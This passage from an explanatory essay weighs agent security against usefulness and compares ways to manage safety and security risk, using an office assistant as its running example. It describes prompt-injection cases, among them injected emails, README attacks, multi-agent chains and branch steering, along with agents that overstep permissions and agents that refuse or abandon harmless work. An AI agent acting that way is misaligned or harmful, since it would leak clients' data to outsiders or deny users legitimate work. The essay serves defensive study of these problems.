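| Archives the drafts with access to every client's files | Yes | No | Yes | Pass |
| Refuses because the task sounds risky | No | Yes | Yes | Fail |
| Finds an injected email in the folder and abandons the whole task | No | Yes | Yes | Pass, if the test labels the case malicious |
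| Archives the drafts and sends a supplier the client list he asked for in an injected email | Yes | No | No | Fail, if the test labels the case malicious |

The top two rows get the same refusal score, although the assistant oversteps its authority in one of them. Li and Zhao call the score "provably blind" to restraint. Their proof is simply that the score is calculated only from refusals and labels, so nothing else can change it. The fourth row shows another fault, since the score rewards an assistant that left the bookkeeper's work undone.

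This is a fair criticism of refusal scores but not of every agent test. AgentDojo reports completed tasks and successful attacks separately, so it already distinguishes competence from resistance to attack. It doesn't measure whether an agent shows restraint when it does harmless work with broader access than it needs.

Li and Zhao conclude that developers should enforce least privilege outside the model. A separate program would store the permissions the user granted, check each proposed action against them, and permit the action, narrow it or ask a person. Because the program compares permissions instead of inferring intent from wording, it can't learn the shortcuts that damaged the small agents in the previous section.

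They also treat this as an argument for removing defences from the model itself, which goes too far. A permission check can confirm that the assistant may email a client, but it cannot detect a forged invoice in the email. The model still needs refusal training to handle harmful content inside a permitted action.

### Can a model be told its limits?

Li and Zhao assume that the model never sees the authority it was granted. The main evidence for their argument is *FORTIS* (2026), an earlier study they wrote with others. Models had to choose a skill (a packaged set of instructions and tools) for a task, then choose individual tools. The strongest model chose the wrong skill for more than a third of requests, and agents used only the privileges they needed from start to finish on fewer than 15%. They tended to choose powerful tools because these required fewer details, such as a folder name.

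However, *FORTIS* didn't tell the models to use the least privilege when choosing a skill, and it never showed them which tools were more privileged. The study shows what models do when nobody states a limit, but it can't show that they would ignore a stated one.

*OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make fewer unnecessary tool calls when the prompt lists the tools they may use. The study gave seven models 720 requests in areas such as banking and healthcare, where each unnecessary call exposed private data. Without guidance, the models called between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many tools as the task needed. With an exact list of permitted tools, the ratio was 0.96, and the models still called 95% of the tools they needed.

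The user's permissions can therefore be written in the text the model reads, and models in *OverAct*, which had no attacker, mostly respected them. In Boots's experiment, a small model with an accurate record of the user's permissions still made unauthorised requests in almost half of the attacks. A written list seems a good way to keep an overeager agent within its permissions, but attacks call for enforcement that the model can't override.

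Li and Zhao also claim that no training on a model's inputs and outputs can produce safe actions, because the inputs lack the intent and the authority. This seems true only when they are missing, and a model can learn restraint fairly well if the task is clear. *SkillScope* (2026) used language models to judge whether an action exceeded what a specified task required. About 93% of the actions it flagged did exceed the task, and it caught about 93% of all the actions that did. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes an earlier training method that made models less likely to choose unnecessarily powerful tools, without reducing their general ability to use tools.

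### Who writes the permission list

The exact tool lists in *OverAct* came from its answer key, for which annotators had worked out the smallest set of tools each request needed. Nobody does this for requests in everyday work. When *OverAct* added unnecessary tools to the lists, the models used them roughly in proportion to how many there were, so a list with many extra tools provides much less protection.

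Vague requests make an exact list hard to write. The models in *OverAct* used almost no unnecessary tools when a request was precise, but about 2.7 times as many tools as needed when it was vague. The researchers deliberately set a strict standard for which tools were needed, so they also asked people to rate a sample of the extra calls. The raters considered 93% of them unwanted when the request was precise. When it was vague, they considered 64% unwanted and welcomed 16%. If the bookkeeper asks the assistant to "sort out" a client's folder, there may be no correct list until someone asks her what she means.

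Users don't necessarily write good rules either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, and another relied on a model's review. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

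The people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who decided every action, and 14.5 points less than the model's review. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then usually said yes. Users had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. With four rules and seven excessive actions per person, those 148 made up about 60% of the overreach. People might be more careful with their own money and files than in a simulation.

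A model could instead predict what the user would permit. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports 94.4% accuracy when its model was confident, but only 66.9% when the model had no data on the user's earlier choices. Accuracy means agreement with users, who often grant too much access, according to the same study.

A permission list only partly removes the difficulty that Li and Zhao find in the model, because someone still has to decide what an incomplete request allows. They include this among their open problems. Moving the decision to the list still helps, because if the user or the system fixes the list before the agent reads any outside text, a supplier's email can't change it.

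### Plans that strangers can't rewrite

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other researchers introduced in 2025, applies the same idea to the agent's whole plan. It builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, with one model to plan and another to read untrusted text. Suppose the bookkeeper again wants a summary of a client's audit emails sent to her manager:

1. A planning model sees her request and the tool descriptions, but no emails. It writes a short program that searches the inbox, gets a summary and sends it to the manager.
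2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary.
3. An interpreter runs the program and passes the summary along without showing it to the planning model.

An instruction in an email can distort the summary but can't add a step that forwards the client list. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL's interpreter also protects the data by labeling every value with its sources and permitted readers, then checking those labels against a policy before each tool call. A policy could stop the assistant from sending accounts to an address it found in a supplier's email.

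Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured CaMeL's protection on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work. Across five models, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, even without data policies. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1% to 0.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6% to 0.4%). Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, so this test, which used fixed attacks, doesn't measure how much CaMeL would help it against an attacker who adapts.

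On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The planning model has to write its program before it receives any results, so it needs a description of what each tool will return. The researchers had to add these descriptions to make CaMeL work reasonably well.

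CaMeL's results vary greatly with the model and the policies. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in the original tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all the AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. *MetaPermit* (2026) tested it on MiniMax-M2.7 and found that much of the protection came from runs in which the user's task also failed, often because the agent retrieved the information and then stopped. Those runs met Li and Zhao's condition of resistance but not that of competence. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that, on another model, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with the policy checks off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

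### What CaMeL leaves uncovered

CaMeL's guarantee applies to one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested three agents that were each running CaMeL. One read a database that contained an injection, and a coordinating agent put the first agent's summary into its instructions to the third. The third agent treated the whole message as coming from its user and emailed private data to an outsider. When the researchers made agents pass data and instructions through separate channels, no attack in their benchmark succeeded, but task completion fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

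An agent is also vulnerable when the user tells it to obey a document. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a task in which the user asks the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. With the policies turned off, the planning model wrote a program that carried out whatever the file specified, so an attacker who could edit the file controlled the agent. Kao and colleagues' README attacks exploit the same kind of permission.

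CaMeL also can't verify whether a claim is true. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to send the accounts to the bank if the manager has approved. The plan contains both outcomes, and a false statement in an email can select the wrong one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *branch steering* and don't count it as a breach of CaMeL's guarantee, since the attacker adds no new step. A policy could accept approvals only from the manager's own account, but it would then block an approval he gave by phone, which is the dilemma Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe.

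Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a related weakness. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), an attack through the screen image got past even the strictest added check. Narrow checks missed some kinds of attack, and broader ones interrupted too much legitimate work.

Other designs enforce permissions without a fixed plan. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) keeps private data in a trusted store and gives the model short summaries and reference numbers. A separate program checks the exact recipient, content and context of each action before carrying it out. With GPT-4o mini, this reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 31.5% to 0.6%, while completion of ordinary tasks fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. Ma and Schmid don't claim that every permitted action is what the user meant.

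*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports that its system blocked all but one injection on AgentDojo, with task completion similar to CaMeL's. In the exception, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that mentioned the attacker's chosen hotel. AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack, which is arguably a fault in the scoring.

### Two properties out of three

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a much simpler test, which a firm can apply without rebuilding its agent. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

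- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside

The office assistant has all three, since it reads suppliers' emails, searches client files and sends messages. The firm could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from client files, or require a person to approve messages to anyone outside a trusted list. Each option blocks a step between a malicious email and a leak, whether or not the model recognises the attack. A new session also resets the count because it starts without the earlier text, but the firm would have to make sure the assistant's memory didn't carry an injected instruction into it.

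Meta doesn't measure how much useful work the rule prevents or how many attacks it stops. A trusted client may forward a stranger's text, which weakens the restriction on senders. Human approval is also imperfect. Yan's results imply that people who decided every action individually still approved roughly 40% of the overreach, even with no attacker involved. Meta warns that users may confirm a prompt blindly, and that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions. It presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

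### What better methods can remove

Much of the measured conflict between usefulness and security comes from poor methods. The email assistants that replied under a restrictive mandate had been given that mandate, and SecAlign's training made them worse. The agents in *OverAct* mostly stayed within their limits once someone wrote the limits down. In these cases, developers could improve security without making agents refuse more legitimate work. CaMeL's lost tasks may also be largely due to its design. It lost fewer tasks with stronger models, and *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that another system, Randori, achieved near-perfect security while completing tasks at the same rate as an undefended agent.

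Another part of the conflict comes from missing information, and more caution only changes which mistakes the agent makes. The assistant can't know whether the manager approved something by phone, or which files the bookkeeper meant by "sort out". Someone has to record the approval or answer the assistant's question, which takes time and attention. If nobody can, the firm has to choose which mistake to risk based on how much harm each would do.

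None of these studies measures how many ordinary requests fall into this second group. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian plausibly expect the group to grow as agents work more independently, but their attacks came from scenarios built to contain the ambiguity. A firm could shrink the group considerably by recording approvals where its assistant can look them up.

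## One risk-management process or two

Organisations have to decide which risks to accept when they use the office assistant. In a small accounting firm, the same manager may worry about both lost records and malicious emails. Larger organisations usually divide the work between people who test how a system behaves in ordinary use and people who defend it against attackers. Qi and colleagues and Lin and colleagues define safety and security differently, but both want organisations to manage the two together without abolishing the distinction.

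### The argument for joint management

Their argument has three premises:

1. One weakness can cause both kinds of failure.
2. A measure against one kind can make the other worse.
3. Teams that work separately leave gaps between them.

All three claims are fairly easy to defend, but their implications are harder to determine because "joint management" could mean a monthly meeting between two teams or a single team with one budget and one score for every risk. Most of the objections apply mainly to the single team.

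### One weakness, two estimates

The assistant's over-broad delete tool shows why shared weaknesses matter to a budget. Suppose removing the tool would cost the firm $3,000 a year. The person responsible for accidents expects the removal to prevent $2,000 a year in accident losses, and the person responsible for attacks independently estimates the same saving in attack losses. Each would reject the change as too expensive when deciding alone, but together they would approve it because the combined benefit of $4,000 exceeds the cost.

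The objection is that these two figures are different kinds of number. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, give the usual formula for the total risk per year:

*R* = Σ *fᵢcᵢ*

Here *fᵢ* is how many times a year event *i* happens, and *cᵢ* is the harm it does each time. To use the formula, an analyst must list the possible events and estimate how often each one occurs. Gutfraind and Bier think the novelty and complexity of LLM-based systems make this impractical, especially against adversaries who adapt.

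Suppose attackers send the firm ten malicious emails a year. All ten forge the manager's approval, because that trick works 30% of the time, and each success costs the firm $10,000. The formula gives a risk of $30,000 a year. If the firm blocks forged approvals, it may save only $20,000 of that, because the attackers may switch to another trick that works 10% of the time. That trick's frequency in the firm's records was zero until the firm blocked the better one. Preventing one kind of accident doesn't usually make another kind more frequent.

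Engineers have the same difficulty when they draw failures as trees. A *fault tree* starts from a bad outcome and works down to the basic events that could cause it. An AND gate requires all the events below it, while an OR gate requires only one. Fault trees date from the early 1960s, and security analysts adopted the same structure for *attack trees* in the 1990s. As Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) explain in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, an analyst calculates an OR gate in a fault tree by adding the probabilities and subtracting any overlap, but in an attack tree takes the highest probability, because an attacker will choose the best route.

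Suppose that in any month the assistant has a 1% chance of deleting a record because it misread a request, and a 2% chance of deleting one because it confused two clients. If these are independent, the chance of an accidental deletion is about 3%. An attacker has two tricks, which work 10% and 30% of the time. The attack tree gives 30%, the success rate of the better trick, while the fault tree's rule would give 37%. To combine the 3% and the 30% into one probability, the firm would also need to know the chance that somebody attacks it that month, which it has no good way to find out.

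Some engineers include attacks in fault trees anyway. Kolb and colleagues describe *component fault trees*, in which an attack step counts as one more basic event. Every existing tool for fault trees still works, and an owner who only wants to know whether the factory will stop may not care why. But analysts can then no longer study how failures and attacks interact, or the trade-offs the firm makes between safety and security.

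The objection is therefore right that the manager shouldn't add the two estimates of $2,000 as if they were equally reliable, but the firm may not need the sum. Gutfraind and Bier collect more than 100 strategies from nuclear engineering, medicine and other fields, many of which work without an estimate of frequency. For example, engineers build lifts and aircraft to bear more than the expected load, so that they survive loads nobody predicted. An LLM system could have several different filters in a row, or hand over to a person when something unusual happens.

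Archiving records instead of deleting them is a measure of this kind. It limits the damage from a lost record no matter how often accidents or attacks occur, so people who disagree about the probabilities can still agree to it. Gutfraind and Bier accept that frequency estimates may lead to cheaper measures once there is enough data. That is more likely for accidents than for attacks, since last year's attacks don't reliably predict next year's.

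### When a lock is a fire hazard

A measure that protects against one kind of harm can worsen another. Engineers' standard example is a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps people inside during a fire. Kolb and colleagues also mention passwords, which protect patients' records but slow down medical staff in an emergency, and internet-connected sensors, which help operators monitor a power plant but give hackers more ways into it.

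Much of the work on such conflicts concerns *industrial control systems*, the computers that run pipelines, power plants and factories. These systems used to be physically isolated, so a break-in over a network was hardly possible. Once operators connected them, an attacker could cause the accidents that safety engineers had spent decades preventing. Pietre-Cambacedes and Bouissou (2010), in *Modeling safety and security interdependencies with BDMP (Boolean logic Driven Markov Processes)*, were among the first to model how the two concerns interact. They later joined Kriaa and colleagues (2015) in writing *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems*, from which Kolb and colleagues take four types of relation:

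- *Conditional dependency*: safety depends on security, or security on safety. An emergency shutdown protects people only if nobody has tampered with it.
- *Mutual reinforcement*: a measure for one also helps the other. When developers can see why a model made a decision, they can find its faults more easily and may also notice that someone has manipulated it.
- *Antagonism*: the requirements or measures conflict, as with the locked door.
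- *Independence*: neither affects the other.

The type describes how two particular requirements or measures relate in a given system. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) reports that the outcome of its case study changed dramatically when the same events interacted in different ways. It represents each hazard as a *bowtie*, with a tree of causes on the left, the disruption in the middle and a tree of consequences on the right. In the paper, analyzing independence and conditional dependency requires only the causes, while analyzing reinforcement and antagonism also requires the consequences. This makes sense for the locked door, because judging whether the lock is worthwhile means comparing what happens after a burglar gets in with what happens after a fire starts.

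Safety and security can also conflict in machine learning. Qi and colleagues cite two methods that made image classifiers more robust to attack but less accurate on ordinary images. *Adversarial training* includes attacks in the training data, and *randomised smoothing* classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. The defence training that left small agents unable to do harmless tasks is a more extreme case. Lin and colleagues add that openness about how a model works helps developers find its faults but can also show attackers its weaknesses.

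These cases support the premise well, because a security team that can't see the accident figures can't tell when its new defence has doubled them.

### One concern can crowd out the other

A single team would see both sets of figures but might not give them equal attention. If most of its members trained as security engineers, they will probably settle conflicts in favour of security, and nobody outside the team will have the authority to object.

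Qi and colleagues think much of the documentation for large models emphasizes safety at the expense of security. They searched a 2023 technical report on Meta's Llama models and found 299 matches for "safety" but only five for "security", none of them about attacks on AI. A word count is weak evidence, because a company may well test its model against attackers and describe that work as safety. But Qi and colleagues also say that such reports seldom systematically discuss the models' vulnerability to attack, which matters more than how often they use the word "security".

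Medical devices are a better example. Federal quality rules already required manufacturers in the United States to manage risks, but this general duty was not enough to make them think about attackers. In 2014, the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance to make sure that they explicitly considered cybersecurity, and in 2022 Congress passed a law requiring them to do so.

This history counts against a process that mentions only "risk" and relies on people to remember both safety and security, but not against managing the two together. The remedy was to add security to the assessment that manufacturers already made, rather than to create a second, independent process.

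A focus on security can also lead an organisation to neglect safety. An organisation that judges every measure by whether a determined attacker could bypass it may reject simple measures that would prevent many accidents, such as asking for a client's reference number before a deletion. In *Security methods, safety goals*, Leal (2025) describes how labelling a problem can have this effect. Managers tend to give problems they call "security" to security staff, who measure breaches and may overlook biased treatment or deceptive persuasion. If managers instead call a problem "safety" and ignore attackers, they may produce impressive policy documents for a chatbot that fails at the first competent jailbreak.

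This is Leal's opinion as a practitioner who tests AI systems against attacks. It is plausible, and it suggests that crowding out depends less on the number of teams than on whether someone is accountable for each concern.

### What separate teams miss, and why they separated

Differences in terminology can create gaps in regulation. If academics call for "AI safety" regulation and mean this to cover attacks, policymakers who are used to a narrower meaning could write rules about accidents only. Qi and colleagues warn that security could be left out of the law in this way without anyone having argued against it.

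Research funding can have similar gaps. Qi and colleagues point to a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems that excluded research on securing them against adversaries. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency had a separate programme for defences against attack. A researcher who wants to study whether accidental failures help attackers might struggle to convince either funder that the project fits its programme.

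Older industries separated safety and security for practical reasons. In aviation, safety officials enforce standards for aircraft and operating procedures, while security officials deal with passenger screening, cockpit locks and armed officers on board. The two jobs need different expertise and involve different people. Nuclear negotiators likewise dealt with accidents and malicious acts in separate talks and treaties. Yet the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested in 2023 that its safety and security communities would benefit from collaborating more and sharing knowledge, so even one of the longest-standing separations now seems to have gone too far. The agency's proposal was still far less than a merger.

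The need for secrecy is one reason not to fully merge the safety and security processes. According to Qi and colleagues, the United States often found it easier to share nuclear safety technology with other countries than nuclear security technology, because security information could expose weaknesses in its own systems. Negotiators had to define carefully which they meant, since Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each use a single word for both. A country that agreed to share everything under a broad definition of "safety" might inadvertently promise to disclose its defences.

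AI developers have a similar reason to treat the two kinds of report differently. Customers who read that an agent deletes too much when asked to tidy up can word their requests more carefully, but publishing an email that takes over the agent gives every reader a working attack until the company fixes the problem. The distinction is less clear for agents than it was for reactors, though. Jones and colleagues found that wording that caused accidents on one agent often caused them on others, so a developer that publishes detailed accident reports might help attackers even if it withholds all its attack reports.

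Legal liability is another reason for caution. In the United States, a company that used no guardrails could be liable if its model caused harm. But if the company followed best practice and a user deliberately bypassed the guardrails, Qi and colleagues think a court might find that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm. They call this area of law murky, partly because the industry has no settled standard for defending a model against attack.

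A company may therefore prefer to blame an attacker, and a single team that investigates every incident could come under pressure to find one. Using separate teams doesn't remove this incentive, but two independent accounts are harder to distort than one. The company could also require investigators to record what the agent did and which permissions it used before they discuss anyone's intentions.

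Secrecy and liability mostly limit who may read a record and who should investigate an incident. Neither is a reason to keep a firm's safety staff from knowing which attacks would defeat an emergency stop.

### Whether joint analysis finds more hazards

There is little evidence that joint analysis finds dangers that two separate analyses miss. Its advocates could make a much stronger case if they showed that it does.

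Existing work consists mainly of worked examples. *Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism* uses a method that engineers first developed for safety studies and later adapted to security to rank the risks, accidental or malicious in origin, that could lead to an accident. The study first applies the method to a simple case in which safety and security requirements conflict, showing how an analyst could use the ranking to choose between them. It then models a pipeline and its control system to look for interactions between safety and security.

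This shows that one model can include both kinds of cause, but not that two good analysts with separate models would have missed the same interactions.

Kolb and colleagues compared 14 such methods by what each can express, what it can calculate and where engineers have applied it. They concluded that the nature of the interaction between safety and security "is still ill-understood". Most of the methods extend fault trees, attack trees or both. None adds a new way to represent interactions or measure trade-offs. An analyst can use these methods to diagram the locked door, but gets no special help in noticing that the lock is dangerous.

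One of the 14, STAMP, comes from systems theory, and its extension to security is called STPA-Sec. Gutfraind and Bier describe the approach as a way to find risks that arise from complexity and from interactions between parts. It seems well suited to agents, whose failures often come from a combination of model, memory and permissions, none of which is faulty alone. That apparent fit is a reason to try the method, but a firm can't tell from it how many more hazards the method would find.

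A direct test would not be difficult to design. Researchers could give the same agent to several pairs of analysts. The analysts in half the pairs would work together, and those in the other half would work separately for the same total hours. Testers who didn't know which pairs had worked together would then try to produce each predicted failure. Researchers could answer the question by counting the confirmed hazards that only the joint pairs had found.

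The closest result Gutfraind and Bier report is from a project to reduce hallucinations in a system that answers questions from a knowledge base. Reviewers went through the catalogue of strategies from other fields and judged 15% of them both highly promising and new to the project, which had already considered or adopted another 31%. This suggests that looking outside one's own discipline is useful. However, the project counted measures rather than hazards and left out adversaries, and Gutfraind helped write both the catalogue and the study that assessed it.

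Finding more hazards may also matter less than acting on the known ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and calls for stronger incentives and accountability. Weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff noticed agents reaching the internet. A better method for predicting that hazard would have added little, because what was missing was someone with the authority and willingness to stop the test.

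### What institutions do now

Few institutions have fully merged safety and security risk management or fully separated them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers both in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, but lists them as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. Qi and colleagues note that the framework recommends learning from fields such as transport and healthcare for safety, and using NIST's own Cybersecurity Framework for security. An organisation that follows this advice will carry out two kinds of analysis within a single framework.

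NIST's recent work on agents focuses on what agents are allowed to do and how they prove their identity. The Singapore Consensus describes a suggestion from NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation that developers assign agents levels of trust based on where and how they operate. In 2026 the centre also launched an agent standards initiative, and the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence began work on how agents should identify themselves and obtain authorisation. These topics come from security, but tighter permissions also help with mistakes.

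The Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, goes further towards merging the two processes. Its companion report on agents lists ten hazards in one table and matches each with a principle, such as least privilege, auditability or human oversight. Only one entry, adversarial resilience, is solely about hostile conditions. Others cover both accidents and attacks. The entry for *runtime assurance*, which means checking an agent's behaviour while it works, covers an agent that drifts from its authorised behaviour because its stored data is corrupt, someone has manipulated its context, or its goals have changed without outside influence.

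The companion report divides responsibility by who controls each part of the system. To enforce least privilege, for example, the agent's developer should limit permissions to the current task, the organisation that deploys the agent should decide when it needs fresh approval, and the cloud provider should supply an isolated environment for it to run in. This is a sensible alternative to dividing the work by cause, because the cloud provider can isolate an agent without knowing whether the next problem will be an error or an attack. But the report calls its findings exploratory, and it compiles what developers and governments recommend without measuring how well the recommendations work.

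In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to Leal, it also narrowed the institute's focus to threats such as bioweapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and removed bias and other social harms from its scope. The threats Leal lists are all intentional, so the new name fits a definition of security based on intent. Critics could see the change as security crowding out safety, though the government could also have decided that bias is a job for another body. The new name alone doesn't show whether anyone took over that work.

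AI companies' policies tend to combine safety and security. Leal observes that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework include adversarial testing in what they call safety governance, as do the EU's AI Act and NIST's framework. Some of the companies' technical controls also work whether or not an attacker caused the failure. According to the Singapore Consensus, Anthropic argues that a coding agent needs limits on both the files it can change and the network it can reach, because a compromised agent could use unrestricted access to one to get around the limits on the other. OpenAI turns off network access for its Codex agents by default and lets them edit only the files in the current workspace. Either control would also contain an agent that had misunderstood its task.

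OpenAI similarly drew separate lessons for security and for alignment from the Hugging Face break-in. This avoided an argument over which department owned the problem and allowed for the possibility that the agents needed both stronger barriers and different training.

A combined policy does not guarantee a robust product. Leal tested 24 models set up as company chatbots with identical guardrails and found a successful attack on every one, with success rates from the low single digits to well over 60%. These are one practitioner's figures, and success rates don't measure harm, which may be small when the target is a chatbot. Leal recommends choosing attacks as a security tester would but judging the results by the harm they would cause, such as money lost or data leaked.

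### A risk register for the office assistant

A *risk register* lists what could go wrong, what could cause it and what the organisation is doing about it. The accounting firm's register could begin with four hazards, each with one proposed measure.

| Hazard | Accidental cause | Adversarial cause | Measure | Effect on the other side | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm loses a client's record for good | A vague request to tidy up a folder | An instruction hidden in a supplier's email | Let the assistant archive records but not delete them | Limits the damage from both causes | Reinforcing |
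| A client's accounts reach an outsider | The assistant picks the wrong address | Someone forges the manager's approval | Hold messages to new addresses until the manager approves them | A genuine filing may miss its deadline | Antagonistic |
| The assistant keeps doing harm after it should have stopped | One mistake repeated across hundreds of files | An attacker has taken over the session | An emergency stop switch | Works in an attack only if the attacker can't disable it | Conditional |
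| The firm files a wrong figure with the tax authority | The assistant copies a number from the wrong column | A client supplies a forged invoice | Separate software checks each figure against the source document | Almost none, since the forged invoice is the source document | Independent |

The relations are simplified. The hold on new addresses would also catch some honest mistakes, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from sending one client's accounts to another client whose address is already on the list. Archiving slightly weakens security, because a thief could steal data that the firm would otherwise have deleted. If a former client is entitled to have a record erased, someone at the firm has to erase it by hand.

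Under full separation, one employee lists possible accidents, another lists possible attacks, and neither sees the other's list. This works well for the wrong tax figure, because checking the software and searching for forged invoices have little to do with each other, so separate specialists can handle them.

Dividing accidents and attacks between two employees works badly for the emergency stop. The employee who worries about accidents might put the switch in the assistant's own settings, where it is easy to find. An attacker who controlled the assistant could then turn the switch off. The Singapore Consensus recommends stop mechanisms that the agent can't control, but this employee would have no reason to consider that if attacks were someone else's job. The other employee wouldn't protect the switch either, because they wouldn't know it existed.

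Separate processes also hide the harm caused by holding messages. The person who deals with attacks would see fewer leaks and call the measure a success. The filings delayed by the holds would appear on the other list as unexplained accidents.

**Full merger.** Suppose the firm has one list and gives each hazard a single score. A common method is to rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply them. The firm rates the severity of a wrong tax figure at 4. It rates the likelihood at 3 for a copying error and 2 for a forged invoice. It uses the higher likelihood and gets a score of 12.

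The firm then installs the software check, which reduces the likelihood of a copying error to 1. Someone updates the score to 4 and moves on to the next hazard. But forged invoices are as likely as before and would score 8 on their own, so the single score hides a risk that the firm did nothing about. Kolb and colleagues identified the same problem in trees that merge attacks with failures.

A merged list is short, and for archiving it gives the right answer with the least effort. A firm whose assistant could only read public documents and draft replies might need nothing more. Gutfraind and Bier recommend generic good design for simple, low-value systems, and more specialised methods for systems that matter more or have likely adversaries. The office assistant belongs in the second group because it handles clients' money and reads strangers' emails.

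**One register with two analyses.** In this arrangement, the firm describes each hazard once, by what it would lose, and analyses the two columns of causes separately:

1. One person estimates how often the hazard would occur by accident, using the firm's records and trial runs.
2. Another works out how an attacker could bring it about, and tests the most promising routes on a copy of the system.
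3. Each proposes measures, and the other checks what those measures would do to the other column.
4. The manager decides any conflict and records the reason.

The result resembles a bowtie, with two trees of causes on the left and one shared tree of consequences on the right. Analysts can use averages for accidents and the attacker's best available route for attacks, so they don't have to combine the 3% with the 30%.

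This arrangement does better than separation at the third step. The person checking the emergency stop would ask who could switch it off, and the person checking the hold on messages would ask what happens on the day of a filing deadline. Neither question needs a sophisticated method, but someone must be responsible for asking it.

The manager still has to settle real conflicts, and can sometimes do this without knowing how often attacks occur. Suppose the assistant sends 200 messages a year to new addresses, and holding them makes 1% of them late, at a cost of $500 per late message. The hold costs about $1,000 a year. If a leak of a client's accounts would cost $50,000, the hold is worthwhile as long as it prevents at least one leak every 50 years. The manager can't estimate the rate of forged approvals precisely, but may be quite confident that it is higher than that. If a second person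 could also approve messages, fewer would be late and the hold would be even easier to justify.

This arrangement takes more time than a single list, and the two columns go out of date at different rates. The firm could review the accidental causes once or twice a year, when it has enough new records to change an estimate. It should review the adversarial causes whenever it gives the assistant a new tool or learns of a new kind of attack. It should also limit who can read the adversarial column, because an attacker could use it to rob the firm. The bookkeeper needs to know that the assistant will hold messages to new addresses, but she doesn't need details of the forged email that got past it in testing. Above all, the assistant shouldn't be able to open the register, since anyone who takes over the assistant could then read it.

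A small firm may have only one person to do both analyses. That person can fill in the two columns on different days, first asking how the assistant might cause each hazard by mistake, then how they would cause it themselves if they wanted to ruin the firm. One person may do this less well than two, because people rarely want to break a measure they have just designed. The firm could ask an outsider to fill in the adversarial column once a year, starting with the hazards that would harm the firm most.
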